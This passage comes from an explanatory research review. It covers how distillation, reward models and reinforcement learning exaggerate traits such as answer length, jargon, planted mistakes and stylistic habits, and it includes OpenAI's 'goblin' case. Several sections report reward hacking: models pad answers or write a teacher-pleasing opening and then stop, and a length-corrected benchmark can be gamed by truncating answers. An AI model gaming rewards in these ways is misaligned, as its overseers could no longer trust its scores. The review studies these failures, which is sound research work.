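| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | 30B to 1.7B | 43.2 | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | 30B to 4B | 62.8 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
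| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | 30B to 8B | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.8 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | MiMo-7B to 1.7B | 50.7 | 44.4 | 70.2 |
| Fang, Wang and Pei | 8B to 4B Base | 27.6 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
| Fang, Wang and Pei | 4B to 1.7B Base | 14.2 | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| Fang, Wang and Pei | 30B to 8B Base | 38.9 | 33.8 | 78.4 |

Extrapolation beat plain distillation in seven of the ten comparisons, but the student outscored its teacher in only one, the repeat of the original mathematics experiment. The original programming result was not reproduced at λ = 1.25. When Sun and colleagues tried other settings, the best programming score was 63.6, at λ = 1.5, barely above the teacher's. No single value of λ was best in every case.

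Small differences in the table may be chance. Fang, Wang and Pei trained each configuration once, and a second run of their first pairing at λ = 1 scored 26.1 instead of 27.6. The two large losses are harder to attribute to chance. One involved Xiaomi's MiMo model, while every student came from the Qwen3 family. In both cases the reference was the student's starting point, so the log-ratio mixed the effects of training with other differences between the models. But the same kind of reference worked with the 30-billion-parameter teacher in three other rows, so a mismatch does not always cause harm.

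Stronger extrapolation did worse. In Fang, Wang and Pei's first pairing, the score fell from 32.1 at λ = 1.25 to 23.3 at λ = 2, which is below the score for plain distillation.

### What extrapolation enlarges

Fang, Zhong and colleagues measured how the gap between a teacher's and a student's log-probabilities varies by type of token. They had the student write 8,192 answers to mathematics problems and sorted the tokens by fixed rules. Style tokens included phrases such as "let's" and "finally", answer labels and formatting marks. Mathematical tokens included numbers, operators and technical terms. The average absolute gap was 1.23 for style tokens and 0.35 for mathematical ones, a ratio of 3.5.

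When the student's starting point is the reference, ExOPD amplifies this gap, so a style token gets a larger push, on average, than a mathematical one. Mathematical tokens were nearly eight times as common in these answers, though, so they probably still received more of the total push. The measurement also does not show that style tokens are useless, since a phrase like "let's check" can introduce a real check.

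Two of the later methods provide indirect evidence that extreme log-ratios cause the damage. Sun and colleagues reduce the extrapolation on tokens where student and teacher disagree strongly. By the end of mathematics training, their average λ was about 1.85, well into the range where a uniform λ can fail, yet the student scored 47.7. Without this reduction, it scored 43.4, below plain distillation.

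Fang, Wang and Pei limit how far the student's target may move from the teacher's probabilities at each token, and consider only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. In their first pairing, this method scored 47.2 with extrapolation and 34.2 without it. Removing the limits on distance but keeping the 16-token restriction lowered the score to 42.7. Extrapolation can therefore be very useful when it is prevented from promoting tokens that the teacher almost never produces. These methods also differ from ExOPD in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

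### A mistake planted in the teacher

The clearest demonstration of caricature comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew which trait was bad. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models score eight shopping products and return the scores as a list. They trained a teacher to end the list one product early in about a fifth of its answers. A student that already made this mistake 1.3% of the time then learned from that teacher, with its own starting point as the reference.

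At λ = 1, the student's error rate rose to about 21%, close to the teacher's 19%. At λ = 1.4, the student made the teacher's mistake about 49% of the time, more than twice as often as the teacher. This roughly matches the 44% or so that the extrapolation formula predicts from the two models' starting rates.

Another student had the opposite fault of continuing past the end of the list. It needed to learn to stop sooner, but it also learned to stop too soon, which it did in 9% of answers at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 1.4. When the teacher lacked the planted mistake, the student almost never stopped early at either setting.

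Extrapolation did not usually spread a mistake the student almost never made. Students that began with practically no early endings did not acquire them within 42 training steps at λ = 1.4, except in one run. Each update to a token is proportional to the student's probability of writing it, so the probability of a very rare token hardly changes, however strongly the formula favors it. This protection is temporary, because three of eight students acquired the mistake in a longer run of 210 steps at λ = 1.

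### Why the answers get longer

Answers were also longer with ExOPD in several later tests. Fang, Wang and Pei let models write up to 31,744 tokens, and answers from ExOPD and several other methods came close to that limit in two of their three pairings. They propose that extrapolation gives too much weight to rare tokens that repeat or prolong the reasoning. Two other methods that extrapolate, including their own, kept answers comparatively short, so going past the teacher does not necessarily make answers longer.

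Some of the extra length is useful. Li and colleagues trained a small student on mathematics with values of λ from 1 to 2 and tested it under two limits on answer length. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, a larger λ lowered accuracy because more answers hit the limit before reaching a result. When the limit was doubled, a larger λ raised accuracy. The same student can therefore score higher or lower than its plainly distilled counterpart, depending on the limit. Whether the change is an improvement also depends on how much the model's users care about time and cost.

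Distillation can also lengthen answers without any extrapolation. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found runs at λ = 1 in which answers grew until they hit the length limit, while the average grade from the teacher rose and accuracy fell. They attribute this to averaging the grades over all tokens. Suppose the 100 tokens of a faulty argument have an average grade of −0.5. Adding 900 filler tokens with a grade of zero raises the average to −0.05 without improving the argument.

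In other runs, answers shrank to almost nothing because the student learned to write a stock opening that the teacher graded highly and then stop before the difficult part. *PowerOPD* (2026) also reports large swings in answer length under plain distillation and traces them to extreme log-ratios. A λ above 1 adds to a problem already in the grading, so extrapolation only partly explains why answers lengthen under ExOPD.

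### Other ways to amplify a difference

Extrapolation does not need a teacher's grades. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, apply the same rule to a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

new weights = trained weights + α × (trained weights − starting weights)

Their method, ExPO, needs no further training, only a choice of α. But its effect on behavior is harder to predict, because a network's probabilities do not change in proportion to its weights. In Yang and colleagues' tests, extrapolating a single teacher's weights gave 45.8 in mathematics and 61.0 in programming, slightly below the teachers themselves. Averaging the two teachers' weights before extrapolating gave 45.0 in mathematics and 62.6 in programming, compared with 47.7 and 62.0 for a student that learned from both teachers through ExOPD.

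Pairs of weak answers can also supply a direction of improvement. Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Across 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model built from the same base with help from much stronger systems such as GPT-4o. Copying weak answers can make a stronger model worse, but the difference between a weak answer and a weaker one still indicates which direction is better. T-REX relied on the same principle when it learned from ranked but mediocre games, and surface traits pose the same risk here.

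In image generation, amplifying a difference is routine. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in a 2022 paper of that name, makes two predictions at each step, one with the user's text prompt and one without:

guided prediction = with prompt + (w − 1) × (with prompt − without prompt)

The prediction without the prompt acts as the average face, and a w of 1 means no exaggeration. Raising w makes pictures match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, and at high values the colors become unnaturally saturated. Saharia and colleagues (2022), who developed Google's Imagen generator, explain that a high w pushes pixel values outside the range of the training images. Users still choose values far above the 1.25 that worked for language models, and a common default in the Stable Diffusion generator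 is 7.5.

All these methods keep the two ends of the comparison fixed or tie them to something outside the model. Fang, Zhong and colleagues tested a method that does neither. They rewarded a student for its own differences from its pretrained version and recalculated those differences after every round of training, so each round exaggerated the result of the last. The student broke down rather than becoming a caricature, with its average answer length falling from about 1,750 tokens to 6. None of the final model's 10,560 test answers was correct. When the researchers kept only the differences that a teacher also favored, the student scored 52.6, compared with 42.9 for plain distillation.

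### Exaggeration in human learning

People also exaggerate categories they learn by contrast. In *Extrapolation Under Caricatured Representations*, Silliman and Kurtz (2021) taught students to sort squares of different sizes and shades into two groups that differed mainly in shade. The students then saw pairs of squares from one group and chose the more representative square in each pair. In one critical pair, one square was within the range of shades they had studied and the other was more extreme than any of them. Of 65 participants, 54 chose the extreme square for one group and 55 did so for the other.

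In earlier work that Silliman and Kurtz describe, people who tried to produce an average member of a category made it too different from the contrasting category. When a category lies between two others, people favor its middle, so the effect depends on the comparison. The contrasting category therefore has a role similar to the reference model's. This similarity does not establish a shared mechanism, since participants may have chosen the extreme square simply because it was farthest from the boundary and easiest to classify.

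## Length, lists and jargon in language-model training

Chatbot training can exaggerate a surface trait in two stages. A reward model may favor the trait more strongly than people do, and reinforcement learning may then push the policy to show more of it than the training answers did. Researchers have measured both effects for length, which commonly correlates with quality in chatbot answers, as survival time does in video games. For lists and jargon, they have measured the first effect.

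*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) first examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection used to train many open reward models. In pairs where only one answer had a given trait, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. These figures alone do not show that annotators liked lists or jargon, because an answer with a list may also have covered more points, and a writer who knows the technical terms may be right more often.

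### Isolating one trait

To isolate a trait, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer with more of that trait, keeping the rest the same. In one example, a plain remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to remove the trait, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions. They did not compare the first rewrite with the original because rewriting can also fix a mistake or smooth a clumsy sentence, and any such general effect should be present in both rewrites.

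They made 100 such pairs for each of five traits: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair by majority vote, and four reward models trained on Skywork scored the same pairs. The table shows how often the people and the models chose the version with more of the trait.

| Trait | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about the same |
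| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The rise from 65.5% in the training pairs to 89.5% in the tests probably comes from the test itself, which holds the content fixed and leaves little but the layout to judge. People who saw the rewritten pairs chose the lists about as often as the models did, so the models probably aren't exaggerating a human taste for lists.

Length and jargon are better evidence of exaggeration. The reward models usually preferred the longer version, which people usually rejected. The models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, but more than twice as often as people did.

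Across all five traits, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the correlation between having more of a trait and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. Adding a trait therefore tended to raise an answer's chances with the reward model and slightly lower them with people.

Some of this disagreement is noise in the human judgments. The researchers measured agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%. Agreement on length was 71.9%, below the 75% that judges would reach by picking between the two answers at random. Judges could also declare a tie, which lowers agreement somewhat. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is too wide to be due to chance, but the majority's verdict on any single pair is a weak standard.

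The study does not settle where the reward models' preference for longer answers came from. In the rewritten pairs, people leaned toward the shorter version, and length had about the same correlation with people's choices in the Skywork comparisons. The preference therefore probably did not come from longer answers winning more often in those comparisons.

The researchers also used three commercial language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. This is a problem for research on length, because most experiments on chatbots rely on such judges to decide whether answers have improved.

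### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a trait and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The original winner is still labeled the better answer, so the reward model is trained not to prefer a worse answer because it contains jargon or padding. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each trait.

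Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but by only 3 for length, which could easily be chance. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, though these changes could also be chance. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection. The original models had chosen lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training against these traits moved the models away from human judgment.

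Training against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the models' preference for the longer version from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so their study does not show how much a chatbot's answers would have changed.

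### From the reward model to the policy

Singhal and colleagues traced the effect of length from the comparisons to the policy. They used WebGPT and two other collections. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one more helpful than the other. The last column of the table shows how much of the reward gain remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

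| Data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after training | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 and 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 and 94 | 27% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 and 257 | 53% |

WebGPT's comparisons had the weakest preference for length, but its reward model had the strongest, probably because little else in the data was easy to learn. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of new pairs, not much better than the 55.7% it would get by always choosing the longer one. The RLCD reward model reached 80%.

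The course of training supports this explanation. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the models confidently got right, and the shorter one in pairs they confidently got wrong. The models seem to have learned a rule about length from a small number of easy pairs and then applied it to the harder ones.

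The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length, leaving few similar ones to compare. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, the policy's answers stayed closer to their original length and the share rose to 15%. The 53% figure for Stack may be too high because those answers were already near the experiment's length limit and could not grow much.

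Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons about harmlessness, it gave longer answers slightly lower scores, and training a language model on this reward did not make its answers longer. This may be because refusals are short and usually harmless. The answers did become strange in other ways, so the reward probably favored surface traits other than length.

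### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is 1 when an answer has the target length and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter than that. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Language-model judges compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's. On WebGPT, they preferred the length-trained policy's answers 56% of the time and those of the policy trained on the learned reward 58% of the time. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

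Two results suggest that the judges did not simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward. The researchers also had the original model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens, but the judges preferred them only 48% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty accounts for the difference. Repetition is an easy way to lengthen an answer, but the original model rarely repeats itself, so the penalty discourages repetition more than it discourages added description. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies wrote longer answers but won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

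The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the learned rewards than against longer answers. By the judges' measure, rewards learned from tens of thousands of comparisons improved the policy hardly more than a token count and a KL penalty did.

### Attempts to stop the growth

The same team tried to limit length at several points in training. Their changes to reinforcement learning included a heavier KL penalty, a penalty on long answers, and leaving long answers out of the updates. These usually produced shorter answers than ordinary training did, but the answers still grew longer than the original model's. The penalty on long answers worked only on RLCD; on the other two datasets, training with it did not raise the reward at all.

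Changing the reward model's data had more varied effects. The researchers balanced the comparisons so that, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this gave the best result of the study. Answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so it did not come only from longer answers winning more often in the data.

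Another method added training pairs in which an answer to the question ranked above an answer to a different question. These pairs teach relevance rather than length. On WebGPT, they cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly improved the reward model's accuracy. The trained policy's answers then averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the judges liked them about equally well. This suggests that a reward model relies less on length when it has something else to learn. But no method worked on all three collections.

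### Growth without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, both relative to the reference model, so its only reward is the implicit one described in the previous section. Developers adopted it widely because it is simpler than reinforcement learning, and it might have avoided the length problem.

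Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models on two collections in which the preferred answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones. In one, a set of conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected answers 75.7. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average.

The researchers then checked whether the implicit reward favored longer answers. They found little or no such preference on the training answers. On the policy's own answers, which were much longer, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. Someone who had checked only the training answers would have found almost nothing wrong. The feeding robot's reward model failed in a similar way.

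Adding a penalty for each token to the DPO objective kept answers close to their original length. At equal average lengths, models trained with this penalty won up to 20% more often than ordinary DPO models. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a later method made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites another, SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores answers by their average log-probability per token instead of the total.

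### What longer answers may add

Judges who prefer longer answers may be favoring the extra information those answers can contain, so the preference is not necessarily a mistake. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability is how likely a judge is to accept the answer, which depends on things like consistency and toxicity but not on length. Information mass is how much information the answer contains, and it generally grows with length.

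The WebGPT outputs include examples of both. One question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. Before training, the model chose paper and plastic cups. Afterward, it correctly chose iron and aluminum nails and explained in a paragraph why the other options were wrong. Another question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer was one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model added comfort, safety, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that not rolling out of bed was mostly a matter of choice.

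If length carries information, Singhal and colleagues' comparison of similar-length answers is too strict, because it leaves out any improvement that came from making an answer fuller. Their 2% is the share of the reward gain that length cannot explain, but the other 98% was not necessarily worthless.

The rewritten pairs help to separate the two explanations. When GPT-4o lengthened an answer under instructions to change nothing else, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time, while the reward models chose it 60% of the time. Extra information cannot explain this difference unless the reward models responded to something useful that people missed. The separation is imperfect, because lengthening an answer can also add information. In the paper's example, the longer version of an answer about exercise adds that 30 minutes a day is recommended and that exercise lowers the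 hormone cortisol.

### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

Another approach is to leave the answers alone and correct the comparison. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that instructions about length alone could change its results. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

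They corrected for this by estimating what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. Their formula for the probability that a model wins is

P(win) = logistic(m + φ × tanh(d) + t)

Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, and d is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The tanh function levels off as d grows, so each further increase in length has less effect. Dubois and colleagues fit the formula to the judge's past decisions, then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

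Suppose two models are equally good, so m and t are zero, and suppose φ is 1. If one model's answers are a standard deviation longer, tanh(d) is 0.76 and that model wins 68% of the time. With the length term removed, it wins 50%.

After this correction, the baseline's win rates under the two instructions were 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance. Many open models trained with human feedback dropped in the ranking, while commercial models with shorter answers rose. GPT-4's win rate, for example, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%.

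Agreement with Chatbot Arena suggests that the AI judge overrated length more than people did. This agreement does not show that people's preference for length is sound. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena users may also respond to surface features.

The correction can also remove too much. If a model's answers are better because they are fuller, the formula attributes part of that advantage to length and subtracts it. The corrected score estimates how models would compare if they were forced to write equally long answers, which is not the situation users face. The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues took a weak set of answers, cut most of them to a few characters, and left alone the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The formula attributed the losses to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the size of φ reduced it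 to 12.2%.

### Rescaling the reward

If longer answers succeeded because they contained more information, a policy that kept its answers short should score lower. Li, Lou and colleagues tested something close to this in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), using a method they call group relative reward rescaling. It modifies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. Training then makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

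The usual way to limit length is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Li and colleagues object that a policy can then gain by writing less, whether or not the answer is any good. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, for instance, the shortest wrong one gets the highest score. Lamparth and colleagues found another side effect, a model that became overconfident and less accurate under a length penalty. Li and colleagues multiply instead:

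new reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

R is the original reward, between 0 and 1, and the average is over the group. With α at 0.33, the value used for mathematics, a correct answer of average length scores 0.75. A correct answer half that length scores 0.86, and one twice that length scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores zero at any length, so shortening it gains nothing. Comparing each answer with its own group also avoids a larger penalty on hard questions, where all the answers tend to be long.

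Too heavy a length penalty could make training discourage the best answers, so Li and colleagues use the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a reward at or above the group's average. For chatbot training, they set α at 0.00133, which means an answer of twice the average length loses only about 0.13% of its reward compared with one of average length. Even this small penalty can have an effect, because GRPO divides each reward difference by the spread within the group. The penalty determines which answers training reinforces when their scores are almost the same, but it hardly matters when one answer is clearly better.

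The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from Chatbot Arena and tested them on two benchmarks with AI judges, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Only the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, using the correction described above.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
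| Rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. Training with the rescaled reward raised the score to 92.8 and left the length almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens.

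For the smaller model, whether training appeared to help depended on the benchmark. Under ordinary training, its score rose by 19 points on Arena-Hard, which does not penalize length, and fell by 6 on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. The correction is unlikely to have lowered the score by penalizing useful detail, because the rescaled version matched the ordinary version on Arena-Hard with 42% fewer tokens. The extra length therefore brought no advantage even where the judge was free to reward it.

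Both benchmarks depend on AI judges, but the method also did well on mathematics problems, which are scored without them. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 52.4% to 57.1% with ordinary training and to 60.1% with the rescaled reward. Its answers averaged 13,213 tokens before training, 11,079 after ordinary training and 7,923 with the rescaled reward. On MATH-500, an easier set, ordinary training lengthened the answers from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 without improving accuracy. With the rescaled reward, the answers averaged 1,764 tokens and were slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter, though they did not test this separately.

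A program checked the mathematical answers during training, so a learned preference for length cannot explain why they grew longer on MATH-500. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, points to how training averages over tokens. If every token counts equally, a long correct answer has more influence than a short correct one, and the policy learns to pad. Learned rewards that grade reasoning step by step can add to the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, they give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

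### When reward models penalize length

Developers of newer reward models have curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they generated a wrong answer and a correct one, each about 180 words long, then had a language model lengthen the correct answer to about 480 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

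All five failed this test, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models were more likely to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The five included Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Li and colleagues used. Ordinary training with this model still doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. Curating the comparisons was not enough to stop the growth, and a test on padded arithmetic is a poor guide to how a policy will answer open-ended questions.

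## Exaggerated style and personality

A reward for a particular personality can also reinforce surface traits much odder than length. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose written instructions called for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for this style, and the models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

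ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and rose further with GPT-5.4. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. The personality's instructions could explain part of this difference, since goblins are a playful choice of metaphor. To check whether the reward also contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". The preference was therefore widespread, but this percentage doesn't measure how strong it was.

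OpenAI based the reward on a style it had described, not on a demonstrator's behavior. The case only loosely fits the definition of a caricature, because there was no demonstrator to compare with the model on how often it mentioned goblins. It is direct evidence that optimizing a reward can exaggerate a surface trait, but it does not test a reward inferred from demonstrations.

### How the habit spread

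OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other. If the rate doubles in both, Nerdy answers still contain the same share of all creature words, so a high share doesn't mean the increase was limited to those answers.

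Developers can then pass the habit on by training a model on its own answers. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favors playful answers.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers happen to contain "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the word appears more often in the model's next practice answers.
4. Developers include some of these practice answers in the examples for supervised fine-tuning.
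5. The model learns to copy the examples, goblins included, and uses the word even more readily.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy whatever the examples contain, so the habit can outlast the reward that started it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. It is unclear how much of this increase came from copying, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and the reward may still have been in use. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

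### Why a style classifier can reward exaggeration

Exaggeration is easier to define when a model imitates a real author, because we can measure how often the author shows each habit. Authorship style transfer is the task of rewriting a text in another author's style without changing its meaning. Whether exaggeration increases the reward depends on how the reward measures style.

One approach is to train a classifier to recognize the target style. *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (2020) uses the classifier's estimated probability that a sentence has the target style as a reward, and trains the model to maximize it. Even a perfectly accurate classifier can favor exaggeration under this rule. Suppose an author begins 10% of sentences with "And", while other writers do so 2% of the time. A classifier applies these rates to a 20-sentence text, treating sentences as independent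 and starting with even odds that the author wrote it.

| Sentences beginning with "And" | Odds that the author wrote the text |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 of 20 (the author's own rate) | 5 to 1 |
| 6 of 20 | 4,700 to 1 |

The classifier correctly estimates that a text with six sentences starting with "And" is very unlikely to come from the other writers, but it does not estimate whether the author would write that way. A policy trained on its estimate would therefore be rewarded for starting sentences with "And" three times as often as the author does.

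*Incorporating Stylistic Lexical Preferences in Generative Language Models* (2020) instead rewards closeness to the author's own statistics. It measures six properties of the vocabulary and computes

reward = 1 / (error + ε)

The error is the typical distance between the text's six values and the author's, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Using a habit too often now lowers the reward as much as using it too rarely by the same amount. This removes the incentive to exaggerate these six properties, but the reward doesn't measure any others.

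### What happens when models train on a style score

More recent systems compare texts using an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent style. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, rewarded a model for moving its text's embedding toward the target author's and away from the original author's. In early trials, some models learned to write nothing or almost nothing, which was a breakdown rather than a caricature. The researchers added a penalty for changing the text's length.

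With the penalty, training on preferences derived from the style reward raised the style score from 0.137 to 0.164, where 1 is a perfect match, while a measure of similarity in meaning fell from 0.754 to 0.733. In another experiment, the model had much more text to learn from and rewrote English essays to resemble those of people with a different native language. The style score rose from 0.286 to 0.655, and similarity in meaning fell only from 0.917 to 0.897.

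In *AuthorMix*, Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) included meaning in the reward and also measured style with a second scoring model that was not used in training. They rewrote literary texts in the styles of ten authors, with 16 samples from each. The table compares their method with the 2024 system, which they retrained with and without reinforcement learning, and with a prompted model.

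| Method | Style score used in training | Separate style score | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 system, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 2024 system, with reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| AuthorMix | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted with 16 samples | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Reinforcement learning gave the 2024 system the highest score on the measure used in training, but the separate score did not improve and the system's output lost more of the meaning. This looks like mild over-optimization, but the evidence is weak because the 0.02 gain is small compared with the variation between texts, and the combined reward for style and meaning stayed at 0.29.

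AuthorMix kept more of the meaning, perhaps because it gave reinforcement learning less to change. It first trains small add-on networks to write like authors with plenty of available text, then learns only about 128 numbers that control how strongly to apply or suppress each network. Human judges rated its fluency at 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for a version of the 2024 system trained on preferences. Their style ratings barely correlated with the automatic style score, and the judges agreed little with one another, so it is unclear whether readers would notice a gain in that score.

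These figures don't measure whether a model exaggerated its target author's style. The style score measures how much of the distance to the author's embedding a rewritten text has covered. It cannot exceed 1, and a text that overshoots loses points just as one that falls short does. Thillainathan and colleagues do report that AuthorMix often changed plain texts too little.

*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that could be overshoot but doesn't establish it. The researchers trained a model to write stories like Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. The network that supplied the reward gave these stories an average similarity score of 0.893, but gave pairs of real passages by the same author an average of only 0.679. The two averages come from different tests, and the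 passages varied in length and came from different books. Even in a fair comparison, a high score would not prove exaggeration. A story close to an author's average style could also score well, just as an average face resembles most faces more closely than they resemble one another.

Direct evidence of overshoot in author imitation is therefore thin. To find it, researchers would need to compare how often an author's habits appear in the author's own work and in the model's output, before and after reinforcement learning. Exaggeration is better documented in related tasks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training a small model to write stories for high rubric scores raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6. With the paper's own training method, the measure was 7.5. In image generation, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rewards that keep rising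 late in training while colors become oversaturated and pictures over-stylized.

### Learning a style from a few demonstrations

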